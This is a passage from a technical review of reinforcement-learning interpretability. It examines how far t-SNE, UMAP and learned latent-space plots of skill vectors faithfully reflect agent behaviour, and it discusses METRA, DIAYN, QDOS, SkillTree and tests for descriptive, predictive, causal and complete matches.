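3. It moves the dots in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), where pᵢⱼ combines p(j|i) and p(i|j).

Suppose a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 10, and σ is 1. Their probabilities are 0.82, 0.18 and practically zero. Changing the distances shows which features of the original space the plot loses:

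- If all distances are ten times larger, σ also becomes ten times larger and the probabilities stay the same. A tight cluster and one ten times as wide can therefore look equally big. The same applies to a whole dataset, so the overall spread of a plot contains no information about the original scale.
- If the farthest point moves from 10 to 1,000, its probability remains practically zero. The width of a gap between clusters therefore depends very little on the true distance.
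- If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, each exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out. The probabilities don't change, although the distances are now 31.6, 31.7 and 33.2. The farthest point used to be ten times as far away as the nearest and is now only 5 per cent further, but the plot can look exactly the same.

The third case is realistic for activations. Independent noise in each of 1,024 activations adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which can leave all the points almost equally far apart. t-SNE can still draw these points as well-separated clusters. The clusters may reflect a real difference, but the gap between them doesn't show how large that difference is.

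The projection usually preserves neighbourhoods better than the sizes of clusters or the gaps between them, because the divergence it minimises is high when original neighbours end up far apart. The same data can still produce different layouts, depending on the starting positions.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, showed how unstable t-SNE plots can be, using agents that play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They plotted the network's internal features for nearly 25,000 game states. The layout changed drastically when they halved the number of states, and it changed again with a different random seed. t-SNE also split single groups of similar states into many small islands, so even the number of clusters in a plot can mislead. They judged the changes by eye and did not measure the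 distortion, but two layouts of the same data with different gaps can't both show those gaps accurately.

UMAP also works from nearest neighbours and adapts its scale to each point, so the sizes and gaps in its plots need the same caution. Remman and Lekkas used PaCMAP in their Mountain Car study. This method also pulls together some pairs of moderately distant points to preserve more of the overall layout. A sensible minimum for any of these methods is to repeat the plot with several seeds and settings and disregard patterns that appear in only one plot.

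### Clustering rollouts and naming the clusters

Clustering replaces a visual judgement about groups with a calculation, although a person still has to interpret the result. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Represent each rollout, or each stretch of one, as a vector or a path in a latent space.
2. Group the vectors or paths with a clustering algorithm, preferably before reducing them to two dimensions, so that distortions in the plot can't affect the groups.
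3. Watch several rollouts from each group, including some from its edge, and give the group a name.
4. Reduce the data to two dimensions and colour the dots by group.

Remman and Lekkas found their mixed Mountain Car groups at the third step. In a more complex environment, a person who watches only two or three typical videos may name a group after behaviour that many of its members don't share.

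*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) applied clustering to groups of agents. Its method, MOHBA, needs only recorded states and actions. An encoder takes a whole trajectory and returns one vector for the group's joint behaviour and another for each agent. A second set of networks learns to reproduce each agent's actions from the current state and that agent's vector. Unlike skill vectors, these vectors only describe behaviour and do not control it, because the agents never receive them.

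MOHBA's prior over joint vectors is a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, which Omidshafiei and colleagues chose because it produces discernible clusters. The training therefore favours clusters to some extent, whatever the agents do. For the plots, the researchers identified nearby vectors by their distances in the full latent space and used PCA only for display.

In one simple game, two agents earn a reward if both enter circle A, or if one enters A and the other enters circle B, but not if both enter B. Each agent learned to go to A in some training runs and to B in others, so four combinations were possible. The joint latent space had three main clusters, which matched the three rewarded combinations.

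A more demanding example uses the half-cheetah, with one agent controlling the back leg and another the front. Omidshafiei and colleagues picked two rollouts whose vectors were close together for the back leg but far apart for the front. When they overlaid the video frames with the torso aligned, the back leg moved similarly in both rollouts and the front leg did not. This is better evidence than a name given to a cluster afterwards, because the videos could have shown that the plot was wrong about these rollouts. However, it is only one hand-picked pair.

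They also tested how much information the joint vectors contain. In a game where three agents climb hills, a small network had to predict the agents' final level of dispersion, out of five, from the joint vector alone. It was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for uniform guessing. The vectors therefore contain information about dispersion, but a reader who inferred the level from the latent space would often be wrong.

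### Hide-and-seek and the expert labels

Omidshafiei and colleagues used OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which let them compare clusters with labels that other people had chosen. Two hiders and two seekers compete in a space with movable boxes and a ramp. OpenAI had published versions of the agents from different stages of training and labelled them by their characteristic behaviour. The study used four of these versions: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, and ramp defence.

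The researchers recorded 100 rollouts of 200 steps from each version, shuffled them and trained MOHBA without the labels. They coloured the dots by label afterwards and found clusters that "correspond well" to the experts' names. For the seekers, running and chasing was clearly separate from the other three. Ramp defence also appeared slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, perhaps because seekers struggle to find the hiders during both ramp defence and fort building.

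The shuffling means that MOHBA recovered the groups from behaviour alone. But the main comparison is visual, with no score for how well the clusters match the labels. The labels also apply to versions of the agents, not to individual rollouts, so a rollout from the fort-building version is labelled "fort building" even if the hiders fail to build a fort. MOHBA could therefore separate the four versions by some other difference, such as how fast the agents move, and the colours would match just as well. The result is good evidence that the latent space separates the four policies, but weaker evidence that it separates them by the behaviours they are named after.

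### A map that the agent learns during training

Zhang and colleagues responded to the instability of t-SNE by building the projection into the agent. A small network reduces the agent's internal features to two numbers, which place each point on a map, and a second component assigns the point to the nearest of eight cluster centres. Both train alongside the policy. The small network learns to preserve the similarities between points in the full feature space. It applies one fixed formula to distances in both spaces, so unlike t-SNE, it doesn't rescale each neighbourhood separately.

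Once training ends, the map is a fixed function, so a given state always appears in the same place, and changing the seed or the number of states no longer moves the dots. This stability follows from the design and doesn't show that the map is accurate. It also applies to one trained agent, and another training run could produce a different map.

In the game Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom on the far right, the eight clusters had descriptions such as "walks on the ledge and prepares to jump to a higher ledge". Zhang and colleagues hired 15 people to watch clips grouped by cluster. For two of three games, each person rated from 1 to 5 whether the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill, whether they matched the description, and whether the skills helped the viewer understand the agent. The average ratings were all between 4.1 and 4.5.

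These ratings are high, but we don't know how people would have rated clips grouped by another algorithm, or random groups with equally plausible descriptions. The raters also received the descriptions instead of writing their own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few clusters have two interpretations.

They used the clusters to explain a mistake in Ninja. The agent switched to the "touch the mushroom" cluster when the wall at the right-hand edge came into view, whether or not there was a mushroom. In one episode with a wall and no visible mushroom, it stayed in that cluster while walking back and forth on a ledge for a long time. This suggests that the agent uses the wall as its cue. Removing the wall or moving it away from the mushroom could test this.

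The paper's larger claim is that reinforcement-learning agents group situations by meaning on their own, but its method complicates the evidence. The added training objective makes the clusters denser, and Zhang and colleagues say this effect carries over to the agent's own features. The policy also receives the cluster number as an input, so the map changes the network it depicts. When the researchers plotted an ordinary agent's features with t-SNE, they saw no clear clusters, although a t-SNE plot cannot reliably show that clusters are absent. The modified agents scored about as well as ordinary ones, but their clusters may not exist in an agent trained without these changes.

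### What experts found in a UMAP plot

In *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) built an interactive tool for plotting agents' behaviour and tested it with eight machine-learning experts. The tool reduces the states from many episodes to two dimensions with UMAP and joins consecutive states with lines. It shows all the agents in one plot so that users can compare them. A clustering algorithm that takes time into account proposes groups, which the user can name. Other views show the policy network's activations next to the states, or plot the change from one state to the next together with the action.

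The state plot appears beside a chart of rewards and an image of the game at the selected moment. Six experts tried a first version on three Atari games. They often didn't use the state plot because they found it hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. Instead, they used the reward chart and game images to find interesting moments. Metz and colleagues then added clearer labels, explanations and new views. Two of the original experts and two new participants tested the revised version.

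The four raters liked a view that merges nearly identical states and highlights points where trajectories split, and rated it 5.5 out of 7. The tool's rating for comparing agents rose from 4.4 to 6.0, but the 6.0 comes from only two people.

In a study of the submarine game Seaquest, five experts compared five stages of one agent's training, and four of them identified the key skill, returning to the surface for oxygen. Two experts first noticed it in the state plot, where it formed a distinctive pattern. They also worked out that a dot's vertical position roughly matched the submarine's position on the screen, and that its horizontal position followed the agent's prediction of future reward. Only two of the five realised that the agent also has to collect divers before it can refill its oxygen.

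The study had no group that used the tool without the state plot, so we can't tell how much the plot contributed to these answers. The sequence of events suggests that the plot was most useful for finding unusual moments. People learned what was happening in those moments from the game images and the rewards.

### Changing the skill vector gradually

Instead of looking for structure in recorded behaviour, a researcher can change the skill vector and watch the result. Choose two skill vectors, z₁ and z₂, and mix them:

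z(λ) = (1 − λ)z₁ + λz₂.

To move between two skill vectors, researchers increase the mixing weight λ from 0 to 1 in small steps and run the policy from the same starting state each time. If the agent was trained on vectors of length one, they rescale every mixture to that length. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mixture is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes about (0.71, 0.71). For two opposite vectors, the halfway mixture is (0, 0), which has no direction and can't be rescaled, so the path has to go round the circle instead. If behaviour changes gradually with λ, researchers conclude that nearby skill vectors select similar behaviour, at least along that path.

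*Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* reports such a test for its method, QDOS, which learns skills from recordings of both successes and failures. An encoder compresses each stretch of 20 steps into a skill vector of eight numbers, and a policy learns to reproduce the actions from the state and that vector. Training gives more weight to stretches that lead to higher rewards. When the researchers moved gradually between two skill vectors in an Ant maze, the robot's direction or speed also changed gradually.

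This test examines behaviour directly, which no picture of the skill vectors can do. However, the result is described only in words, without the number of pairs tested or a measure of smoothness. A mixture can also represent behaviour the agent cannot perform from its current state, so smooth changes between some pairs don't guarantee smooth changes between others.

### Does a wider spread mean more diverse skills?

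The QDOS researchers encoded recorded behaviour with QDOS and with a rival, SUPE, which treats good and bad recordings alike. They cautiously read the wider spread in a t-SNE plot of the encodings as a sign of more diverse behaviour.

The inference is weak. t-SNE discards overall scale, so if the researchers ran it separately for each method, the spreads are not comparable. Even if they ran it on both sets together, it adapted its scale to each neighbourhood. More importantly, the dots for both methods are encodings of the same kind of recordings, so a wider spread may reflect how an encoder arranges behaviour already in the data. QDOS also trains its encoder to recover randomly drawn skill vectors from the rollouts they produce, which encourages the encoder to use more of the space.

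The rollouts are better evidence than the plot that QDOS has several distinct skills. In the kitchen environment, specific skill vectors consistently made the robot arm open the microwave or move the kettle. In the maze, they produced coherent movements such as going north or turning left. But the researchers do not report how varied SUPE's rollouts are by the same standard, so the claim that QDOS has more distinct skills than SUPE rests mainly on the plot.

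Task results can't settle the question either. When an Ant had to push a ball to a goal, QDOS scored 80 and SUPE scored 27 over three training runs, but their skills differ in quality as well as diversity. On one kitchen task, QDOS scored a perfect 100 with a moderate weight on diversity and 83 with a higher weight, slightly below SUPE's 85. A more direct comparison would run both policies on the same number of random skill vectors from the same starting states and measure how much the rollouts differ.

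### Choosing a few skills with a decision tree

A designer can avoid much of this interpretation by giving the agent a short list of skills and a readable rule for choosing among them. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for robot arms. The method first learns 8 or 16 skill vectors from recordings by assigning each stretch of behaviour to the nearest vector. A decision tree then chooses a skill at regular intervals based on the situation, and a neural network, the low-level policy, turns that skill into movements.

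During training, each branching point in the tree gives a probability of going left or right (a "soft" decision), so ordinary reinforcement-learning methods can adjust the tree. Wen and colleagues then record the trained tree's choices and fit a simpler tree to them, in which every branching point compares a single number with a threshold. An invented example is "if the kettle is left of this position, use skill 4; otherwise, use skill 9".

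In a kitchen task with four parts, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle, a decision tree with three levels of questions completed 3.03 parts on average. A tree with six levels and 64 end points completed 3.25, while a neural network that chooses continuous skill vectors completed 3.08. When Wen and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to that network's behaviour, without the short list of skills, the tree had 987 end points and completed 2.11 parts. In a second kitchen task, the neural network did slightly better than the tree.

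Someone who reads the tree can see exactly why the robot switched from one skill to another. The tree is the part of the controller that makes the choice, so the explanation can't differ from the actual rule as long as the robot runs the same tree the reader sees. A t-SNE plot of a neural network, by contrast, may not match the rule the network follows.

The skills still need names. Wen and colleagues kept each of the 16 skills fixed in turn and measured how often it completed each part of the kitchen task. These rates describe what each skill does and are more informative than its position in a plot. But some skills complete more than one part, so a short name such as "the kettle skill" can be incomplete.

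The tree also doesn't explain the movements within a skill, which a neural network computes. If the arm knocks over the kettle during skill 4, the tree shows why the robot chose skill 4 but not why the arm moved as it did. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A short list of skills also suits a kitchen with a few separate jobs better than an Ant that can run in any direction, since 16 evenly spaced headings would be 22.5 degrees apart.

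## What it means for a projection to match behaviour, and how to test it

A plot of a latent space can match one aspect of an agent's behaviour but not another. Suppose a plot of a METRA-trained Ant shows a straight ray to the right for the skill z = (1, 0), and the floor coordinates show that the robot ran east. A reader can conclude that the plotted rollouts went east. The reader would need separate evidence to conclude that the same skill takes the Ant east from other parts of the floor, that rotating the skill vector slightly turns the run slightly, or that the runs differ only in direction.

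### Four kinds of match

A projection is faithful to the extent that what it shows about behaviour is true of the policy's rollouts. It helps to separate four kinds of match, because a projection can have one without another.

| Match | Claim about the policy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Rollouts of the plotted skills move where the plot shows | Repeat the skills from the same starting state and compare the plot with an independent record, such as floor position |
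| Predictive | The skill vector foretells behaviour from states that played no part in the plot | Write down a prediction, then run the skill from new states |
| Causal | Changing the skill vector changes behaviour as the geometry implies | Keep the starting state fixed, turn z by a known angle and measure the change |
| Complete | The projection leaves out little of the behaviour that matters to the reader | Try to predict other features, such as gait or joint angles, from the projection and measure the error |

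For METRA's Ant, a projection can be a descriptive match without being a predictive one. A plot of rollouts from the Ant's usual starting point can be accurate, but the GenDa experiments showed that the same skill vector produces a different path when the Ant starts elsewhere.

DIAYN's skill codes can match behaviour predictively but not causally. Skill 12 might produce a backflip from every starting state, which makes its code a good predictor. But all one-hot codes are equally far apart, which implies that switching from skill 12 to any other skill changes behaviour by the same amount, even though skill 13 may be almost the same backflip.

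If the Ant's heading turns by 30 degrees whenever z turns by 30 degrees, the match between z and heading is causal, but the plot may still omit the Ant's gait. A projection that keeps all 29 numbers of the Ant's state preserves all the recorded position and pose information, but it does not show where a skill would lead from a new starting point.

All four tests need a baseline, because the policy chooses actions partly at random. If ten runs of one skill end within two metres of each other, a prediction that misses by two metres is about as good as it can be, but the same error would be poor if the runs ended within ten centimetres of each other.

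### Measurements of METRA's steps

Zheng and colleagues measured how METRA's latent displacements relate to the skill vector, although they were testing a theory of METRA rather than a plot. They trained METRA with a two-dimensional latent space on the Ant for 20 million environment steps. They then drew 10,000 random transitions from the replay buffer and computed the latent displacement Δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) for each.

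The average squared length of Δ was 0.9884. The theory predicts exactly 1 for the best encoder, because enlarging the outputs of an encoder with a lower average would increase the training objective until the average reached the limit of 1. For example, if the average were 0.81, dividing all outputs by 0.9 would raise it to 1 and increase the objective by 11 per cent.

They cite the spread of individual squared lengths around this average as evidence that some steps exceed METRA's limit. If no squared length exceeded 1, an average of 0.9884 would allow at most 2.3 per cent of the pairs to have a squared length below 0.5, so a wide spread is possible only if some pairs exceed the limit.

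They also subtracted the skill vector from each displacement. The residuals, Δ − z, approximately followed a normal distribution with the same width in every direction. When they scaled each displacement to length one, the directions were spread evenly around the circle.

The even spread is evidence that the agent moves in all directions of the latent space, but not that the agent follows its skill vector z. An Ant that ignored z and wandered in random directions would produce the same result. The measurements also come from the replay buffer, which contains rollouts from earlier versions of the policy. Readers of a plot usually want to know how the finished policy behaves, and its rollouts might follow z more closely.

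### Where the residual is centred

Zheng and colleagues conclude from these results that the displacement under skill z follows a normal distribution centred on z, but this conflicts with the measured step length. If the conclusion were correct, the average step would equal the command, which would be a strong form of descriptive match.

Suppose Δ = z + noise, where the noise has an average of zero and a variance of σ² in each of the two dimensions. The skill vector z has length one, so the average squared length of Δ is 1 + 2σ². Any noise makes this greater than 1, but the measured average is 0.9884. With 10,000 transitions, sampling error is too small to explain the difference. The average displacement must therefore be shorter than z for at least some skills.

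The histogram of residuals would not show this if it combines all the skills, as it appears to. Suppose the average displacement is only 0.8z. The average residual for each skill is then −0.2z, which points opposite to z. But the skills are spread evenly round the circle, so these shortfalls cancel when the histogram combines them, and the combined residuals are centred on zero. Their distribution would also look almost exactly like a bell curve. Even an Ant that ignored z entirely would produce residuals centred on zero, as long as it moved equally in all directions.

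The width of the distribution is more informative than its centre. If the average squared length of Δ is 1, the residual's variance in each dimension is

1 − a, where a = E[Δ·z].

The variance is 0 if every step equals z, 0.2 if a is 0.8, and 1 if the agent's steps don't depend on its skill vector. The quantity a is also METRA's average reward per step, which the training program already computes. Reporting a for each skill, from fresh rollouts, would show how far the encoded state moves in the commanded direction.

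### Why a path can be readable when its steps are not

To see what such numbers mean for a plot, suppose each displacement is 0.8z plus independent noise with a variance of 0.18 in each dimension. The average squared length is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, close to the value that Zheng and colleagues measured.

A typical step moves 0.8 forwards and about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18) to one side, so it points about 28 degrees away from the skill vector. About 3 per cent of steps go backwards. Over several steps, the forward movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the sideways noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number.

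| Steps | Movement along z | Typical sideways movement | Typical angle from z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 28° |
| 25 | 20 | 2.1 | 6° |
| 100 | 80 | 4.2 | 3° |
| 200 | 160 | 6.0 | 2° |

Suppose somebody plots 48 skills spaced 7.5 degrees apart and tries to identify each one from the direction of movement alone. They would be right about one time in ten after one step, and about four times in five after 100 steps. A picture of whole rollouts can therefore look clear even if the skills are hard to identify from a single step. A controller that chooses a new skill every 25 steps gets a noisier response to its commands than the full-length rays show.

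The improvement with length depends on the noise being independent from step to step. If the Ant drifted 0.2 to the left on every step, its path would point 14 degrees away from z no matter how long it ran. The path would still be straight, so straightness alone is not evidence that the encoded state follows the skill vector. An alignment score is also hard to interpret unless we know how many steps it covers.

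### The circularity objection

Even a perfect alignment between latent displacement and z may reveal little about behaviour, because training aims to produce it. The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training adjusts the encoder so that latent displacement points along the skill vector in the stored rollouts.
2. Training adjusts the policy so that its steps produce latent displacement along the skill vector.
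3. If both adjustments succeed, a plot of encoded rollouts shows rays that line up with their skill vectors.
4. Readers want to know about behaviour that they can describe without the encoder, such as whether the Ant ran north or opened a microwave.
5. Therefore, the alignment in the plot is weak evidence about that behaviour.

The first two premises restate METRA's objective, and the third follows from them. The measurements on the Ant illustrate the problem, since both the length and the direction of Δ come from the trained encoder. They test whether the encoder and policy meet the objective, without using any floor coordinates or joint angles.

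The conclusion is right about which behaviour the rays represent, but the plot still contains some information. Tangled rays would be a sign that training had failed. The encoder receives only the state, so if repeated rollouts from one starting state form separate rays for separate skills, the skills must have led to different states. METRA limits how far the encoding can move in one step, so a long ray requires many steps, and small movements around a fixed pose should not produce one.

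The objection is more serious for DIAYN, because its discriminator can identify skills almost perfectly even when the agent only shakes on the spot, as happened on the half-cheetah.

A natural test is to use measurements that do not come from the encoder. Park and colleagues plotted rollouts of METRA and ten other methods in the simulator's floor coordinates, with a different colour for each skill. If neighbouring colours fan out in order both on the floor and in the latent space, the encoder cannot be the only source of that order.

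Floor coverage is also independent of the encoder, but it is less suitable for testing the match because it doesn't measure which skill produced which movement. Shuffling the skill vectors among the same runs would leave the squares the Ant covers unchanged, but the plot's geometry would no longer correspond to anything on the floor.

### Reaching goals as an outside test

Goal-reaching tests this pairing because METRA picks the skill vector that points from the agent's encoded state to the encoded goal. If φ scrambled the layout of places on the floor, this rule would usually pick the wrong skill, and the Ant would not reach the goal even if its latent displacement followed z closely.

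Park and colleagues compared METRA with LEXA, DIAYN and LSD on five goal-reaching tasks, using eight training runs. Unlike METRA, LEXA trains a separate policy to reach goals. METRA did best on all five. LEXA had some success on three but struggled with the Ant and with the humanoid that learns from images.

Zheng and colleagues repeated this kind of test for METRA and CSF. For the Ant, they drew 50 random goals with coordinates between −50 and 50. Because a success rate counts a rollout as successful if the agent is at the goal at any moment, they instead measured the fraction of the rollout that the agent spent at the goal. CSF did better than METRA on the Ant but somewhat worse on the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen.

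The two scores can differ greatly. An Ant that reaches its goal at step 120 of 200 and runs through it in 4 steps counts as a full success, but its staying fraction is 0.02. If it stops at the goal for the remaining 80 steps, the fraction is 0.4.

The staying fraction can be low even when the projection is correct. Continuous skill vectors have length one, so they all command movement. Close to the goal, φ(g) − φ(s) is short and its direction can change abruptly from one step to the next. An Ant might overshoot because the skill space has no command for staying there, even if φ locates the goal correctly.

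A high success rate is similarly ambiguous, because the rule can choose a new skill at every step and so correct earlier errors. If φ were an exact map of the floor but the Ant always headed 60 degrees to the left of the commanded direction, the Ant would still get closer with every step and would reach the goal on a spiral path twice as long as a straight line. With an error of 28 degrees, the path would be only 13 per cent longer than a straight line. Reaching the goal therefore shows that the Ant moves in roughly the right direction, but not that the angles in the plot are accurate.

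A stricter version of the test would choose the skill once, at the start, and hold it. The Ant with the 60-degree error would then never get closer than about 8.7 metres to a goal 10 metres away. Running both versions from many starting points would help show whether the Ant reaches goals because the geometry is accurate or because it corrects its course along the way. Both versions test only the features that define the goal, so an Ant that reaches the right spot with a dragging leg would pass.

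These results are good evidence against the claim that METRA's latent space is merely self-consistent. For position, at least, its directions are accurate enough to guide a robot to places the researchers chose. The results support the predictive and causal readings of a position plot more strongly than a picture of coloured rays does, but they provide little evidence about its completeness.

### Why equal returns do not mean equal behaviour

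Some studies evaluate a latent space by whether it reproduces the agent's return, the total reward over a rollout. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) uses this test for a latent space in which each point represents a whole policy.

The encoder takes 32 state-action pairs from one rollout, in no particular order, and returns a vector of 32 numbers. The decoder is a policy that takes this vector and the current state and chooses an action. It learns to reproduce the original actions. Training also arranges the vectors so that policies with similar returns lie close together.

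Li and colleagues obtained varied behaviour by training agents with different trade-offs between forward speed and energy use, and keeping versions from throughout training. This gave them about 500 policies for each type of robot. They then encoded a rollout, ran the decoder with the resulting vector, and compared the new returns with the original ones. On the half-cheetah, the relative differences were "largely below 10%".

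The comparison covers only two numbers, the forward return and the energy return. The forward return adds up the robot's speed at each step, so a half-cheetah that runs steadily at 4 metres per second has the same forward return as one that alternates between 2 and 6. The energy return subtracts the squared torque at each of six joints, so torques of 0.6 and 0.8 lower it by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 in either the back or front leg. A robot that pushes itself along with its back leg could therefore have the same returns as one that pulls itself along with its front leg.

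Because the decoder was trained on individual actions, the reconstructed behaviour probably resembles the original in other ways too, but the returns cannot confirm this. Comparing joint angles, or when each foot touches the ground, would be better evidence.

The study also shows that describing known policies is easier than predicting new ones. Li and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts returns from the vectors. They scaled returns to a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. The formula's error was 0.029 on policies from the training set and 0.201 on other policies. The second error is about seven times the first but still well below 1, so the vectors clearly contain information about unfamiliar policies. Li and colleagues also plot returns as colours that change smoothly across the latent space, but the training is meant to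 produce that smoothness, so the plots are weaker evidence than the error on unfamiliar policies.

### Predicted and actual effects of moving in the latent space

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of deliberately changing a policy's vector. In each of 100 tasks on the half-cheetah, they started from a random vector and set a target for the forward return and a limit on energy use. An optimiser then changed the vector until the predicted returns met both requirements, without running the robot.

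According to these predictions, 98 of the 100 searches succeeded. When the researchers ran the resulting policies in the simulator, the actual forward return differed from its target by 11.67 per cent, and violations of the energy limit were 0.13 per cent. Without the training that orders vectors by return, only 11 searches succeeded and the target error was 40.8 per cent. The arrangement of the latent space therefore corresponds to controllable changes in speed and energy use.

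Rollouts are necessary because predictions can differ from what happens in the simulator. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues let the optimiser move freely in all 32 dimensions. It entered regions far from any training policy, where the predicted returns diverged from the actual ones and the decoder no longer produced coherent behaviour. Their full method avoids this by restricting each move to directions in which the nearest training vectors vary.

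Readers of a plot should treat the blank areas between dots with the same caution. Every blank position has coordinates, but the agent may never have behaved in a way that corresponds to them. The surrounding dots do not guarantee what a policy there would do, even if a smooth colour gradient seems to indicate it.

### Changing the network's activations

Plots of a policy network's activations raise the same question about cause and effect. A group of activations may coincide with turning left without contributing to it. In 2022, Li, Peng and colleagues, in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, addressed this by changing single activations while a robot was moving. (Their first author is a different Li.) The policies had no skill vector, and most had learned only one task. The method has four steps:

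1. Run the trained policy for five episodes and record the output of every unit in the network, along with movement quantities such as speed and turning rate.
2. Convert each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is during each short stretch of time.
3. For each movement quantity, choose the unit whose spectrogram differs least from the spectrogram of that quantity.
4. Replace the unit's output with a constant value and observe how the movement changes.

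The first three steps find only a correlation. A unit could vary at the same frequency as the Ant's turning rate because both follow the rhythm of the legs. The fourth step tests causation by changing the unit while the rest of the network works as usual.

The method sets the sign of the constant from the timing of the two signals. It computes ρ = 1 − |2p|/π, where p is the average phase difference between the unit and the movement. When the signals rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so a positive constant should increase the movement quantity. When they are half a cycle apart, p is π and ρ is −1, so a positive constant should reduce it, and an experiment could refute either prediction.

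A positive value in one unit made the Ant robot move left, and a negative value made it move right. Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot trained only to move forwards, did a backflip when the researchers activated units matched to height, pitch and knee force. A plot of Cassie's ordinary rollouts would not have shown that the network could produce this movement.

The most precise test used ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose policy already accepted a turning command. Li and colleagues set that command to zero and steered the robot through the matched unit instead, using a feedback controller to adjust the unit's value based on the remaining heading error. The robot followed its target heading about as accurately as it did with the turning command.

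These experiments are strong evidence that the chosen units can influence the matched movements, but weaker evidence that they control those movements during normal running, because a constant value can put the network in a condition it never reaches by itself. The researchers also usually found the constant by trying several values, and ANYmal's feedback controller could correct for a poorly calibrated unit, much as recalculating z does in goal-reaching. Step three always returns a best-matching unit, even if no single unit is responsible. Applying changes of the same size to randomly chosen units would show how specific the effect is.

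In a further experiment, people steered simulated cars by activating such units when a car needed help. One set of driving policies completed 75 per cent of unfamiliar routes alone and 95 per cent with this help, although people intervened for fewer than three steps per episode on average. The improvement shows that the units are useful controls, but it does not measure how accurately their labels describe the car's behaviour, because people could see the result and adjust.

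The experiment is simpler for a skill-conditioned policy, because z is already an input. A researcher can restore the same starting state, rotate z by 10, 30 and 90 degrees, and compare the changes in floor heading with those angles. Repeating this from many states tests whether the geometry predicts behaviour reliably or only near the usual starting point.

### Testing the plot on its readers

A projection can match behaviour in every measured respect and still fail as an explanation if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. The user studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Metz and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about the conclusions people draw, because neither measured how well a plot alone helps people predict what an agent will do next.

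A direct test would have participants make such predictions. They would first study a latent-space plot of 24 Ant skills, along with a few floor tracks that show how the plot is rotated relative to the floor. They would then see a new skill vector and a new starting point, and mark the direction they expect the Ant to run. After they answer, the researchers would run the skill and measure the angle between the marked and actual directions. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average, and the variation between repeated runs of the same skill would indicate the best achievable score.

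The test needs comparison groups. One group could see the same plot with the colours shuffled among the rays, which would show whether people use the pairing of skills and paths or only the overall fan shape. Another could watch videos of the same 24 skills without a plot. If this group predicted as well as the people who saw the original plot, the plot might still save time, but it would not give people a better understanding of where the Ant goes than the videos do.

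To test completeness, researchers could ask participants to predict other features, such as whether the Ant will trot, drag a leg or fall over, and to state how confident they are. If a plot shows only position, their answers should be no better than those of people who never saw it. Low confidence would then mean that they recognised the plot's limits, while high confidence in wrong answers would mean that the plot misled them.

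## Behaviour that the latent space merges, omits or cannot produce

An encoder with two outputs has to map many different states of the Ant to the same latent point, so two rollouts that look different on video can look the same in a plot of the latent space.

### Two gaits on one path

Suppose one Ant trots east on all four legs, while another hops east on three legs and drags the fourth, and both advance 5 cm per step. The encoder keeps only floor position and maps 5 cm to one unit of latent distance. After 200 steps, both Ants are 10 metres east of the start, and both latent paths run from (0, 0) to (200, 0) with the dots in the same places.

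METRA's reward doesn't distinguish the gaits either. Under z = (1, 0), every step of either gait earns the maximum reward of 1, so chance events early in training may decide which gait the agent learns. A single policy could also trot under its eastward skill and drag a leg under its northward one. The plot would then show two equally long rays at right angles, and a viewer would probably conclude that the Ant runs the same way in both directions.

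The mistake matters when conditions change. If a low ledge lies across both routes, the trotting Ant may step over it while the other Ant's dragged leg catches. If the motor in that leg fails, the dragging gait hardly changes, but the trot may collapse. A viewer who relied on the plot would predict the same outcome for both gaits in each case. The plot would show a difference in speed, because a slower gait leaves its dots closer together, but not its cause.

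These two Ants are invented, but Park and colleagues expect METRA's encoder to lose this kind of detail. More latent dimensions could preserve the leg pose, but plotting more than two on a page would require a further projection. It is simpler to colour each dot by a quantity that φ omits, such as which feet touch the ground. This works only if the person drawing the plot already suspects which quantity is missing.

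The choice of skill space also affects which behaviours METRA learns, as it did for LSD. With a discrete set of skills, METRA learned backflips and static postures as well as running.

### Why a full cycle earns nothing

Suppose a movement takes T steps and ends in the state in which it began, so that s_T = s₀. Under skill z, METRA's total reward for the movement is

Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z = 0.

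The intermediate terms cancel, and the remaining difference is zero because φ returns the same output for the same state. This holds for every skill vector and every encoder, so neither longer training nor a larger latent space can change it.

For example, a four-step movement might pass through the latent points (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) before returning to (0, 0). Under z = (1, 0), the rewards for the four steps are 1, 0, −1 and 0. METRA discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the 1 counts slightly more than the later −1. Even so, repeating this cycle forever gives a total discounted reward of only about 0.5, compared with 100 for moving one unit along z at every step.

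Walking also repeats a movement, but each stride leaves the robot in a new place. If φ were the sum of a position part and a pose part, the pose part would return to its old value after each stride, and only the position part would add up over strides. METRA therefore rewards the ground a stride covers, not its rhythm.

If the state omits the agent's x and y position, as in Gymnasium's default Ant, a steady walk traces a closed cycle in state space. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* makes this point about a humanoid whose observations are relative to its own body. The poses before and after a stride are nearly identical, so METRA's reward for the stride falls to zero.

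The backflips that METRA learned are consistent with the derivation. A flip may end in a different place or pose, and some simulators track the total angle of rotation, so the state after one full turn differs from the state before it. A jump that returns exactly to its starting state would appear in the plot as a closed loop. If φ encodes only position, the loop shrinks to a dot, which a viewer could mistake for a robot standing still.

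### A circular space for each period

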